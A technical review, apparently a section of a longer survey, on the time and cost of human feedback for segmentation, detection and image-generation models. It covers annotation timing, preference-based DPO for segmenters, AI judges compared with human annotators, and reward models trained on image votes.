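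The 34.5 seconds does not include redrawing boxes that fail their check. With redrawing, the traditional method's median rises to 55 seconds and its mean to 117. A few hard objects take up much of the time, so a budget based on medians will be too small.

Masks take much longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite 79 seconds to trace one object as a polygon for COCO, not counting checks and corrections, and 315 seconds per object for SBD, whose makers merged five annotations of each object. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with a label for nearly every pixel, took more than an hour and a half per image.

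Drawing a box picks out one of a detector's $10^{12}$ possible boxes and so conveys about 40 bits, while a yes/no answer conveys at most one. A model that already draws decent boxes could have guessed most of those 40 bits. A program can also score every later output against a drawn answer without asking anyone again.

### Points and yes/no questions

Clicking once on an object takes less time than outlining it. *What's the Point* (2015) reports 22.1 seconds per image for labeling PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with one point for each class of object present. Each click took 2.4 seconds. An average image contains 1.5 of the 20 classes, and annotators spent most of their time ruling out the other 18.5, at about a second each.

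*Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) compared two training sets that each take 8.13 hours to annotate, one with points on 1,325 images and the other with full masks on 122, at 239.7 seconds per image. The model trained on points outperformed the one trained on masks. A click is more useful now that models can turn it into a mask. Across 37 datasets, SAM 3, Meta's current segmentation model, reaches an average IoU of 0.66 from one click and 0.85 from five.

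A program can also choose the point and ask whether it lies on, for example, a dog. In *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), each question took 0.8 seconds to answer. Labeling 50 points per image took about 75 questions, because some answers were "no", for a total of 60 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for polygons. A model trained on 50 points per image reached 96% of the performance of one trained on full masks. But two or three people answered each question, to reduce errors. If the 60 seconds covers only one person's answers, as the arithmetic suggests, each image took two to three minutes of labeling in total, which is only modestly less than polygons took.

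### Checking and correcting a model's proposal

When a model already produces reasonable boxes, people can accept or reject them instead of drawing their own. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, trained detectors this way and cut total annotation time by a factor of six to nine. Annotators were to answer "yes" if the box's IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. In a second version, they also named the error, such as a box containing only part of the object. This takes longer but narrows the search for the correct box further. If a box covers only a dog's head, "no" rules out similar boxes, while "part" rules out every box that doesn't contain the head.

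The four-click method, published a year later, probably removed much of this advantage, because drawing a box with four clicks took less time than the 9-second check in the traditional method. Acceptance is also a coarse reward, because a 10 by 10 pixel box shifted 3 pixels sideways has an IoU of 0.54 and passes, just as a perfect box does.

Checking saves more time on masks. For the first Segment Anything model, in 2023, annotators used a tool that drew masks from their clicks, and the time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the model improved. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a longer process, in which one model proposes phrases that might describe something in an image and SAM 3 draws masks for each phrase. One checker then accepts or rejects each mask, and a second decides whether any matching object still lacks a mask. People correct the items that fail the second check.

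The developers timed four versions of the process on images of food and drink, a subject they had not trained SAM 3 or the AI checkers on. The table gives the seconds of human time each version took for one phrase in one image.

| Method, per *SAM 3* | Object present | Object absent | Typical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from the model's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
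| People check, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving people the model's masks saved almost no time by itself. Most of the saving came from the separate checks, and then from having AI do them. Most of it was also in cases where the object was absent, which made up 88.5% of the mix. When the object was present, people still spent two and a half minutes on corrections.

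On video, model proposals increased annotation time from 2,307 to 3,221 seconds per phrase, though annotators found 9% more objects. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), the latest version, makes video tracking faster but doesn't introduce a new labeling process.

A corrected mask can serve as a reference answer for a task reward, and it can also be paired with the original mask as preference data for DPO.

### Comparing, rating and marking faults

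A generated picture has no single right answer that a person could draw, but people can say which of two pictures they prefer. They can compare segmentation masks the same way when drawing one would take too long. Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, found that choosing between two masks of the same small region took 9.4 seconds on average.

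The participants picked the mask with the higher IoU 92% of the time. If each mask is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, an answer with that accuracy carries about 0.6 bits of information. So comparing two masks gives the model far less information than drawing a box with four clicks, and it also takes longer. Comparison makes sense when the alternative is an outline that is slow to draw, when only a specialist could draw one, or when there is no single right answer.

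A rating from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, and ratings show how good each output is as well as which is better. But one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and a person's standard can drift during a long session. Partly for this reason, Jang and colleagues asked people only to choose between outputs. Someone who rates everything a point too high will still make the same choices.

Choices between whole images can be ambiguous. If the left mask is better on the road and the right one is better on the pedestrians, either answer rewards some mistakes. It can help to ask about a small region instead, or to have people mark the faults. The annotators of RichHF-18K, a 2024 dataset of 18,000 generated images, marked the areas that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and the words in the prompt that the image didn't depict correctly. Such marks show where the problem is, but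 they take more work than a single choice.

The next table gives a typical time for each form of feedback, with the nearest available measure of reliability.

| Feedback | Time (seconds) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of an object | 79 | Estimated human F1 of 77.0 for masks in *SAM 3* |
| Box from four clicks | 7 | Detectors as accurate as with traditional boxes |
| Point on a class of object | 2.4 | Annotators wrongly called a class absent 1.0% of the time |
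| Verdict on a proposed mask | Not separately timed | 75.0% match with the majority of other annotators |
| Choice between two masks | 9.4 | 92.0% match with the higher IoU |

The last two percentages are not directly comparable. Judging a mask meant choosing among five answers, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two. The 92% also measures agreement with a formula rather than with other people.

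### How the public preference datasets came about

The public datasets for image generators mostly contain comparisons, but from different kinds of people. For ImageReward, a reward model from 2023, trained annotators rated and ranked pictures, which produced 137,000 comparisons. Pick-a-Pic, from the same year, contains more than 500,000 choices by users of a web app, who typed a prompt, saw two pictures and chose one or declared a tie. The dataset behind HPSv3, a reward model from 2025, has 1.17 million comparisons.

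The largest collection here belongs to Arena, a website where people compare pictures from competing models without knowing which model made which. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million votes from April 2025 to June 2026, covering more than 100 models. At 9.4 seconds per vote, collecting that many from paid annotators would take about 13,000 hours.

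Users who wrote the prompt know what they wanted, while a hired annotator has to guess. But nobody trains or tests these users first, so Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training their model. Developers can build quality checks into hired annotators' work. Papadopoulos and colleagues required annotators to pass a test on five images, then hid one image with a known answer in every batch of ten. *What's the Point* hid ten such images in every fifty, so a fifth of the annotators' work went to checks.

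Votes reflect only what voters notice and care about. Ban and colleagues found that their votes measure general appeal well but are a poor guide to whether a picture includes every object in the prompt. A small dataset of answers to direct questions about missing objects could be more useful for that purpose than millions of general votes.

### Why people cannot score every training sample

Using people's scores directly as the reward, as Pinto and colleagues suggested, would be enormously expensive in a run like theirs. Their panoptic segmentation model trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 128 images, with two sampled outputs per image:

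$$128 \times 30{,}000 \times 2 = 7.68 \text{ million scores}$$

Scoring these at 9.4 seconds each would take about 20,000 hours, or ten people working full time for a year. The 9.4 seconds comes from the segmentation study by Jang and colleagues, where it is the time to compare two masks in a small region. REINFORCE with two samples uses only the difference between their scores, so one comparison per image could replace both scores. That would halve the total to 3.84 million judgments and about 10,000 hours. But choosing the better output doesn't show how much better it is, so every update would have the same weight.

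The comparisons also delay the run, because each step needs 128 of them, which take one person 20 minutes. Twenty people working in parallel could finish a step in a minute, but the run would still take three weeks of round-the-clock work, and the computers would be idle for most of it.

More recent runs are shorter but sample more outputs per step. To tune the image generator FLUX.2, Ban and colleagues sampled 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts at every step, and evaluated the model at intervals up to step 150. One person working at the same speed would need about 450 hours to score the 172,800 pictures, and would have to start again after any change to the training setup.

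By contrast, 64 comparisons take about 10 minutes. Jang and colleagues used that many for most of their datasets, with one training update per comparison. People can therefore supply the feedback directly if the method needs only a few dozen answers. For longer runs, developers need a way to reuse the answers, such as a reward model or a fixed set of pairs for DPO.

### What makes images expensive to judge

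Expert knowledge can add more to the time and expense of annotation than drawing does. Annotators took about a second to rule out a class such as "dog" in everyday photographs. In the food and drink images for SAM 3, annotators working by hand took 71 seconds to establish that something was absent, partly because they had to look up unfamiliar terms. Medical scans and industrial parts raise the same difficulty, and the people who can judge them charge more per hour.

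Other faults are hard to see. In the study by Jang and colleagues, people chose the better of two masks 96.7% of the time when the masks differed by at least 0.18 in IoU, but 84.0% of the time when they differed by less than 0.04. At 84% accuracy, an answer carries less than 0.4 bits of information. If the important errors are this small, a program that compares masks with a drawn reference is a better choice than votes. Enlarging the region also helps. SAM 3's AI checkers see both the whole scene and a view zoomed in on the mask.

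Some judges favor the first or left-hand option, so an output's position can affect the answer. With human judges, the usual precaution is to assign the sides at random, which turns the bias into noise but doesn't remove it. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped shows how large the effect is. Ban and colleagues had an AI model judge certain pairs in both orders, which doubles the number of queries and, with human judges, would also double the wages.

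Image generators can produce violent or sexual pictures, and annotators may see them before any filter removes them. A developer can remove risky prompts in advance, as SAM 3 did with a list of harmful phrases, and let annotators skip a picture without losing pay. But if the developer removes too much, the reward model is trained on few examples of what it should reject.

People also disagree about what looks good, and collecting more votes doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer vivid colors and 40% prefer muted ones. The Bradley-Terry model then scores vivid pictures about 0.4 points higher, and reinforcement learning can push every picture toward vivid colors, including those made for the 40% who prefer muted ones.

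Some disagreements are about what the prompt asked for. If a user requests a country road in an Impressionist style, a woman walking along it may be a welcome addition, but she would be a mistake if the prompt called for an empty road. Ban and colleagues had an AI model classify prompts as strict, neutral or open to additions. Its classifications matched those of two of the researchers on 77.8% of 400 prompts, and on 89.5% when the only question was whether the prompt was strict.

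Preference labels also become less useful as models improve. A comparison between a hand with six fingers and a normal one is of little use once the generator always draws five, whereas a mask of a car remains correct as long as the definition of "car" stays the same. The SAM 3 team retrained the model repeatedly while collecting labels, and kept looking for phrases that led the current version to draw masks for absent objects. A team that collects comparisons should also keep part of its budget for comparing outputs from the tuned model.

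### AI judges in place of people

SAM 3 tests how far an AI judge can replace people on a narrow question. The judge is Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, fine-tuned on human verdicts. SAM 3 compares it with people on items that several people had already judged. It sets aside one person's answer, treats the majority answer among the others as correct, and scores both that person and the AI against it.

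| Question, per *SAM 3* | One person (%) | AI checker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mask good? | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Does any object still lack a mask? | 81.8 | 81.1 |

The AI was therefore about as reliable as one annotator, but less reliable than the majority used as the standard. Reaching this level took around 10 million high-quality human labels, after earlier training on a larger mixed set. For a new subject, the mask-quality checker usually matched people without any new labels, while the checker for missing objects needed a few thousand.

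Labels from these checkers also worked well for training. On food and drink images, a model trained on AI-checked masks at first did slightly worse than one trained on human-checked masks, but caught up as the amount of data grew. Unchecked masks gave much worse results. The AI-checked masks did this well only when combined with high-quality general data that people had helped to label.

AI judges are less dependable at predicting which picture people would like. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compare pictures from tuned generators with those from the original versions. Tuned versions of FLUX.2 also competed on Arena, where the final one scored 69 points higher than the original. On the usual rating scale, this means people would prefer it about 60% of the time. The AI judges picked the final models' pictures 57% to 66% of the time, which is reasonably close.

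The judges did worse at choosing between training methods. One FLUX.2 run used a reward model trained on Arena votes, and another used PickScore, a public reward model. Gemini gave the Arena run a 64% win rate over the original model and the PickScore run 58%, while GPT-5.4 gave them 56% and 61%. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, the judges even disagreed about whether one earlier method had helped, with Gemini giving it a 40% win rate and GPT-5.4 giving it 58%. A developer with only one of these judges could have picked the wrong method without noticing.

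An AI judge can answer more questions than any human team could. For FLUX.2, Ban and colleagues used about 18 yes/no questions per prompt to check whether each picture followed the prompt. If every question applied, the 172,800 pictures would require about 3 million answers. But no human annotators checked the questions, so a badly worded one could affect the reward throughout training.

Before relying on an AI judge, a team should have the AI and several people answer the same few hundred questions, then repeat the SAM 3 comparison on their answers. If the AI agrees with the majority about as often as a single person does, it can take over the routine checks while people handle the disputed cases. The judge that supplies the reward should not also provide the final grade, because the model may have learned to exploit that judge's errors during training.

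### A budget for a small team

Suppose a small company wants to use both IoU and human comparisons to improve a model that segments photographs of ordinary products. It has four annotators and needs separate data for training and testing. The hours below are based on 79 seconds per mask and 9.4 seconds per comparison. The quantities are illustrative.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Masks for the task reward | 400 objects | 8.8 |
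| Masks for testing | 200 objects | 4.4 |
| Comparisons for training | 1,000 pairs | 2.6 |
| Comparisons for testing | 400 pairs, three people each | 3.1 |
| Comparisons of the tuned model's outputs | 1,000 pairs | 2.6 |
| Hidden items with known answers | 10% extra | 2.2 |
| Instruction and practice | 2 hours per annotator | 8.0 |
| Total | | 31.7 |

It would be wise to double this to about 63 hours, because the measured times leave out breaks and most corrections. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, the total is about $1,600. The test comparisons are worth paying for. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate is about five percentage points, so the team could confirm an improvement at a win rate of 60%, but not at 53%.

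If the images need a specialist at $150 an hour, the same plan costs about $9,500. Leaving out the 400 training masks would save roughly $2,900, but training would then have to rely mostly on the comparisons. The team should keep the test masks, because without them it couldn't tell whether the preferred outputs were also more accurate.

For an image generator, the team would need no masks, and its annotators could make about 15,000 comparisons in 40 hours. That is probably too few to train a good general reward model. When Ban and colleagues trained one on about 10,000 votes, the resulting generator beat the original only 53.7% of the time, as judged by Gemini, versus 64.2% with all the votes. Their complete method reached 61.5% with the public PickScore model and only 1,000 training prompts. A small team would therefore do better to start from a public reward model and have its annotators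 test the results and find the faults that the model misses.

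## Teaching a segmentation model by comparisons instead of masks

Jang and colleagues built a training method on choices between two masks, because choosing is much quicker than drawing a mask for a whole image. The method adapts a segmentation model to a new kind of image with one comparison per training image and no masks. In their experiments, however, a program with access to the reference masks made the choices, as in most related work.

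### Turning a disagreement into a question

The method is for open-vocabulary segmenters, which assign each pixel the best-fitting class name from a list the user supplies. Each name goes into a short text template, such as "a photo of a crack" or "There is a small crack in the scene." On specialized images, the choice of template can change the segmentation considerably, even with the same classes.

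Jang and colleagues use 14 templates, so every training image yields 14 candidate segmentations. Software then chooses what to ask:

1. For each pixel, it averages the class probabilities over the 14 templates and computes the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty.
2. It keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest entropy, finds the largest connected patch among them and draws a box around it.
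3. Inside the box, it counts the pixels that two templates label differently, for each of the 91 pairs of templates. The pair with the highest count supplies the two candidates.
4. The annotator says which candidate is better inside the box.

Entropy alone can't show whether the templates disagree or are all uncertain. If seven templates strongly predict crack for a pixel and seven strongly predict concrete, the average is 50/50. The average is also 50/50 if every template predicts 50/50, and then there may be nothing to compare. Counting the labels that differ between candidates identifies a pair that conflicts.

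A question about the whole image would often be ambiguous, because each candidate may be better in a different place. One candidate is more likely to be better throughout a small box.

### The loss inside and outside the box

DPO needs the probability of each output. A segmenter gives separate probabilities for every pixel, so the log-probability of a segmentation is a sum over pixels. Jang and colleagues replace the sum with an average over the box $R$ in which every class counts equally:

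$$S^k_\theta(R) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{c \in U} \frac{1}{|R_c|} \sum_{u \in R_c} \log P^k_\theta(\hat{Y}^k_u)$$

Here $\hat{Y}^k_u$ is the class that template $k$ gives to pixel $u$, and $P^k_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. $R_c$ is the set of pixels in the box that the winning candidate labels as class $c$, and $U$ is the set of classes it uses there. If the winner labels 950 pixels as concrete and 50 as crack, the crack makes up half of the score, compared with 5% in a plain average.

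The preference loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with $S$ in place of the log-probability:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(S^w_\theta - S^w_{\text{ref}}) - (S^l_\theta - S^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the winner, $l$ is the loser, "ref" is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training makes the model more confident in the winner's labels inside the box and less confident in the loser's.

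This loss doesn't strictly follow from DPO. In the original derivation, a term that depends only on the input cancels because both outputs share the same input. Here the two candidates come from different templates, so a constant remains. Jang and colleagues drop it because it doesn't depend on the trainable weights. But the constant belongs inside the sigmoid, where it would change the size of each update but not its direction. They do acknowledge that weighting the classes equally departs from the derivation.

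Changes made inside the box can also affect the rest of the image, so there is a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{cons}}$$

Outside the box, the consistency loss $L_{\text{cons}}$ pulls the losing template's predictions toward the winner's labels wherever the winner's confidence is above 0.8. Nobody has compared the candidates there, so using this loss assumes that the template that won inside the box is also reliable outside it.

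Training uses each image once, for a single update. Only about 72,000 of the model's 434 million weights change, and a step takes 1.6 seconds on one GPU, so 64 images take less than two minutes of computing.

### Results with 64 images

Jang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets from MESS, a benchmark whose images range from street scenes to retinal photographs. The table shows the mIoU of CAT-Seg-L, the strongest of the four models they adapted, after training on up to 64 images per dataset.

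| Images, per Jang and colleagues | No training | Clicks | Comparisons | Masks, one update each | Masks, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scenes | 39.36 | 41.79 | 42.48 | 44.04 | 45.83 |
| Earth monitoring | 35.64 | 34.20 | 40.28 | 41.82 | 46.96 |
| Medical | 29.52 | 51.86 | 51.83 | 55.48 | 73.03 |
| Engineering | 34.22 | 44.15 | 52.68 | 49.18 | 55.91 |
| Agriculture and biology | 36.41 | 42.43 | 42.86 | 44.48 | 47.73 |
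| Mean over datasets | 35.26 | 42.41 | 45.88 | 46.67 | 53.17 |

Comparisons beat clicks on average and nearly match masks when the model is updated only once on each comparison or mask. This is partly because the model learns little from a mask in a single update. With SAN-B, a smaller model, one pass over masks of surgical instruments lowered mIoU from 62.4 to 47.7. On two of the four models, masks still led by about four points even with one update each.

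A developer who had masks would train on them repeatedly, so the last column shows the more realistic alternative, in which masks lead by 7 points on average and by 21 on medical images. But the comparisons take only about 10 minutes of a person's time per dataset. Full masks for 64 images would take more than four hours at the 240 seconds per image that annotators needed for everyday photographs. The advantage over clicks is less certain, because the click baseline uses one click per object. At 2.4 seconds per click, an image with four objects takes about as long as one comparison.

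The gain also varies widely between datasets. On DeepCrack, a set of photographs of cracked concrete and asphalt, mIoU rose from 25.3 to 74.4, but on CUB-200, which contains 200 bird species, it rose only from 21.9 to 22.2. About 60% of the total gain comes from four datasets in which the model only has to separate one kind of structure at a time from its surroundings. Each pixel in such a task has only two possible labels, so if one is wrong, the other must be right, whereas with 200 species both candidate labels can easily be wrong.

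The method's main limit, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge, is that at least one template has to produce a useful candidate. If all 14 segmentations are poor, the annotator can only choose the less bad of the two shown, and training then makes the model more confident in that poor segmentation. A person drawing a mask could supply the right answer even when no template does.

The mean rose from 38.3 with 4 images to 42.3 with 16 and 45.9 with 64, then leveled off at 45.8 with 128. Only the results on engineering images clearly kept improving, by another 1.5 points. A team with time left after 64 comparisons should probably spend it on drawing masks, since it needs some for testing anyway. Jang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for a few of the datasets, and a team without any masks would have trouble telling whether its own images needed a lower rate too.

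Jang and colleagues also generated candidates without text templates. Using flipped and rescaled copies of the image gave a mean of 44.7. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produced less useful candidates and a mean of 39.1. The result with image copies suggests that comparisons could also train segmenters that take no text, although all the models tested here accept text.

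### How much depends on the answers

Removing the preference loss lowers the mean from 45.9 to 40.5, and removing the consistency loss lowers it to 43.5. The consistency loss alone therefore produces about half of the gain. This loss still uses the answer to each question, which determines whose labels the model copies. But some of its effect may come from training the model on its own confident predictions, which requires no feedback.

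Wrong answers do limited damage. Flipping 5% of the answers at random barely changed the gain, and with 20% flipped it was still about 8 points. Because people make most of their mistakes on close calls, Jang and colleagues also reversed every answer for which the candidates' IoUs differed by less than 0.15. That was more than a third of all answers, yet the mean was still 42.4, or 7 points above the untrained model. This is reassuring for anyone who plans to use human annotators, but the test with random flips stops at 20%, so it doesn't show how much the model would improve if every answer were random.

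*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) reports that plain DPO can be fragile when the rankings are unreliable, because a few influential misranked pairs can make the model worse. Averaging the score over a small box, as Jang and colleagues do, may limit the influence of any one pair.

To test whether their program was a fair substitute for people, Jang and colleagues showed 20 participants pairs of candidates picked by the same procedure. The participants chose the same candidate as the program in 92% of 600 judgments, taking 9.4 seconds on average. The method tolerates error rates well above 8%, so people could probably supply the answers. But Jang and colleagues don't say whether the participants had medical training, and laypeople might do worse on an X-ray if they couldn't identify the structures in it.

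The high agreement also means that these human answers contain little information that IoU doesn't. People disagreed with the program in 48 judgments, two-thirds of them on the closest pairs. These could be mistakes, or people may have noticed something important that IoU doesn't measure. Showing the same pairs to several people would help to distinguish the two, since mistakes would vary from person to person, while a real difference in judgment would lead people to agree with one another against IoU. The study shows that comparisons can replace masks as a training signal, but not that human judgment adds anything to IoU, because no human judgment was used in training.

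### Other preferences computed from masks

When a program ranks the pairs by overlap with a reference mask, DPO becomes another way to train on a task reward. Much of the work on "preference optimization" for segmentation does this.

*Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (Nam, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses dropout to get several masks from one model. A program, with no human ranking, scores each mask against the reference mask by Dice, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Dice always ranks two masks of the same object in the same order as IoU. The best mask becomes the preferred one, and the worst becomes the rejected one if its Dice is at least 0.3 lower. The method uses the reference masks both to rank the pairs and in two ordinary segmentation losses, although the abstract describes it as working without direct ground-truth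 supervision.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SAMPO-Path*, work on microscope images of tissue, where a pathologist might click on a few tumor nuclei and want all of them outlined. They simulate better and worse sets of clicks for the same target and automatically label the mask with the higher IoU as preferred. They say they aim to favor masks that reflect the user's intention over masks that "merely maximize overlap scores under a fixed annotation." But they rank their pairs by overlap with a fixed annotation, and no pathologists gave feedback.

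Both groups keep an ordinary mask loss because the preference loss alone can make the preferred mask less likely. The preference loss depends only on how likely the preferred mask is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred mask becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the mask loss to both masks in every pair. A developer who has only comparisons lacks this safeguard and needs another way to stabilize training, such as the consistency term.

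*SARFA* (2026) ranks masks by how closely their radiomic features match those of a reference mask, instead of by overlap. Radiomic features describe a region of a scan numerically, including its shape and texture. This ranking may capture properties that IoU misses, but it still requires a reference mask and involves no human choice.

In *POPEN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use preferences to train a vision-language model that answers with text and masks. Asked what to eat for vitamins, for example, the model should name and outline the fruit on the table. They add noise to parts of the image to get varied masks. A program ranks these by whether they cover the right object in the first half of training, and by how well they follow its edge in the second half. The overlap score on the validation set was 45.4 with this order and 43.1 with random pairs. A team collecting human comparisons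 could try the same order, asking about misplaced masks before edges. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as closer to human preferences, but the segmentation rankings come from reference masks, and ChatGPT made the corrections behind the text preferences.

*Beyond Manual Annotation* (Zhang, 2025) uses REINFORCE to train a small network to place corrective clicks on an image. The reward is +1 if an expert finds the new mask better than the last one and −1 otherwise. Although the paper's subtitle includes "Expert Feedback", no experts took part in the experiments. Instead, a program checked whether Dice had increased, which Zhang lists as a limitation. The method might not save real experts any time. It needs 25 answers per image, which would take almost four minutes at 9.4 seconds each, while tracing one object takes about 79 seconds. An expert would have to give each answer in about three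 seconds to be as fast as tracing.

Sompura's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Padua, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Fine-Tune Vision Models*, is closer in aim to the combination that Pinto and colleagues proposed. It uses sparse human evaluations and reward models to adapt small vision models for industrial use. The abstract reports faster adaptation with fewer labels but gives no figures and doesn't state whether people or a simulation provided the feedback, so it is weak evidence that real human feedback works.

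### Detectors and human preference

Very few studies have trained object detectors with human preferences. The yes/no verdicts that Papadopoulos and colleagues used in 2016 were checks against an IoU threshold, not preferences.

The closest case is *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues, 2024), which displayed boxes from three detectors at five sizes, from half their original area to double. The 123 participants picked the box or boxes that best identified the object, and they consistently favored the enlarged ones. Doubling the area of a perfect box lowers its IoU to 0.5, the lowest threshold in the usual detection score. For one detector, doubling the area of every box reduced mAP from 36.7% to zero.

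Strafforello and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors with a loss that penalizes a box ten times as heavily for being too small as for being too large by the same amount. In a second study, people compared four versions of each box from one of the detectors. Across 660 judgments, they chose the box from this loss 37% of the time, the original 27%, the box from a more extreme version of the loss 21%, and a box enlarged by a fixed factor 14%. The first study's votes inspired the loss but were not used as training data.

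Human judgment does differ from IoU here, though the difference mainly concerns how boxes look on a screen. The outline of a tight box can hide a cat's ears, and a slightly larger box keeps them visible. If a program will use the box to crop the object, a tight fit is probably still better. People's preferences are therefore a good training signal only if the annotators know what the output is for.

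Votes on whole detection results can also be unreliable. In *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022), annotators compared two detectors' outputs on 1,057 images, chosen so that the better output might not be obvious. The two most consistent of the three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used these votes to test a new metric, not to train a detector. Asking about a small region, as in segmentation, might produce more consistent answers.

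### Where people could add something to IoU

Comparisons are best suited to images whose reference mask is open to question. At the blurred edge of a tumor, the reference mask reflects one person's decision about where to draw the line. Suppose the reference is a circle 20 pixels wide and the model draws its circle one pixel farther out. The IoU is only 0.83, even if a specialist would accept either outline. A reward based on IoU would push the model toward the reference. If specialists compared the two outlines and their votes split evenly, the updates would roughly cancel, and the model would not learn to favor either.

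Specialists can also differ systematically. *SPA* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2024) reports that a model trained on one clinician's outlines had a Dice score of 71.3% against that clinician's outlines, but as little as 47.7% against those of other clinicians. In such cases, IoU with a single reference partly measures agreement with whoever drew it. Pooling everyone's preferences would only replace one person's habits with those of the majority.

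SPA instead lets each user steer the result. It samples 48 possible masks, combines them into one recommendation and groups them into four distinct alternatives. A user who dislikes the recommendation picks the best alternative, and SPA generates a new set based on that choice. During training, a program simulated these choices using masks that several clinicians had drawn. Five medical professionals then used the finished system on 100 retinal photographs, working on each until the mask met their own standards. They averaged between 4.3 and 5.0 seconds per image, compared with 6.6 to 8.0 seconds with MedSAM, a model that users correct with clicks or boxes. This is good evidence that people can reach an acceptable mask quickly by choosing among alternatives, but SPA's training never used the professionals' choices.

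The harm from an error can also depend on whether the mask is too large or too small. Zhu and colleagues point out that a clinician diagnosing a brain tumor may prefer to include some surrounding tissue rather than miss part of the tumor. In radiotherapy for a slow-growing tumor, a smaller outline may be preferable because it protects healthy tissue. IoU can give both kinds of error the same score. If a tumor covers 1,000 pixels, a mask that includes all of it plus 250 healthy pixels has an IoU of 0.8, and so does a mask that misses 200 tumor pixels and includes no healthy ones.

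A program can account for one error doing more harm than another if somebody specifies how much more, as the detection loss does with its factor of ten. Specialists may find it hard to name such a number but easy to choose between two masks for a stated purpose. A few hundred choices might be enough to estimate the error weights, which a program could then apply to every training output without further human work.

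A direct test would start with pairs of masks that have nearly equal IoU but different kinds of error. Specialists would choose the better mask in each pair for a stated purpose, and the researchers would train one model with those choices and another with IoU alone. Other specialists would then compare the results without knowing which model produced them. None of the segmentation studies described here ran such a test.

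## Training a reward model on human votes for generated images

Image generation is the part of computer vision where developers routinely use human feedback. There is no reference answer, but people can usually tell at a glance which of two pictures they like more, and users also produce votes when they choose pictures for their own use. The three steps of chatbot RLHF apply almost unchanged, with a picture in place of the written answer.

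### From votes to a score

Developers build the reward model in four steps.

1. Filter the votes. They remove careless voters, unusable prompts and often the pairs on which people disagree.
2. Encode the prompt and the picture. A pretrained network turns the two into a list of numbers, and a small added network turns the list into one score.
3. Fit the scores. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the preferred picture's score relative to the rejected one's.
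4. Test on held-out votes. The usual measure is the share of new pairs in which the picture that people preferred gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

The first widely used reward models date from 2023. ImageReward builds on BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP. BLIP and CLIP are both networks trained on captioned pictures. HIVE, from the same year, extended the approach to image editing by learning a reward from people's judgments of edited pictures. These models learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its relatives, and they soon became outdated. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 on image pairs that included output from newer generators, and their accuracy was only 59% to 66%.

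Ma and colleagues started with better data, adding pictures from newer generators and about 58,000 high-quality photographs to give the reward model examples better than generators could produce. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the team trained the model only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. Such a strict filter removes noise, but it also removes the pairs on which tastes differ, so the model learns little about how much people disagree.

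They also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. With training otherwise similar, CLIP reached 63.5% on their test set, HPDv3, and Qwen2-VL reached 76.3%. A new loss added less. Instead of one score, HPSv3 predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each picture, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(r_A - r_B)\right], \quad r_A \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A, s_A^2), \; r_B \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_B, s_B^2)$$

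If the means are two points apart, the predicted preference is 88% when both standard deviations are zero, but only about 73% when both are 2. Larger deviations let the model make a less certain prediction about a pair without moving the means closer together. This method raised accuracy to 76.9% on HPDv3, and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic votes.

### A generator as the judge

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built their reward model from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generator's core is a diffusion transformer (DiT), a network that turns noise into a picture over many steps, guided by the prompt. They reasoned that a network that can draw a realistic hand must already encode a good deal about what realistic hands look like.

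To score a picture, the software compresses it into the form the generator works on and mixes in 0.5% noise, because the generator's network was built for noisy input. It then runs the result through that network once, together with the prompt. In four of the network's 38 layers, it averages the internal values over all parts of the picture, which gives 2,432 numbers per layer. A second, small network turns the combined 9,728 numbers into a score. Training uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

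Even with the generator frozen and only the small network trained on votes, accuracy on HPDv3 was 72.3%. Training the generator's weights as well raised it to 77.6%. When Yang and colleagues tried single layers, accuracy was 58.7% with the first layer and 72.0% with layer 24, then declined in later layers, so the most useful information is in the middle-to-late layers.

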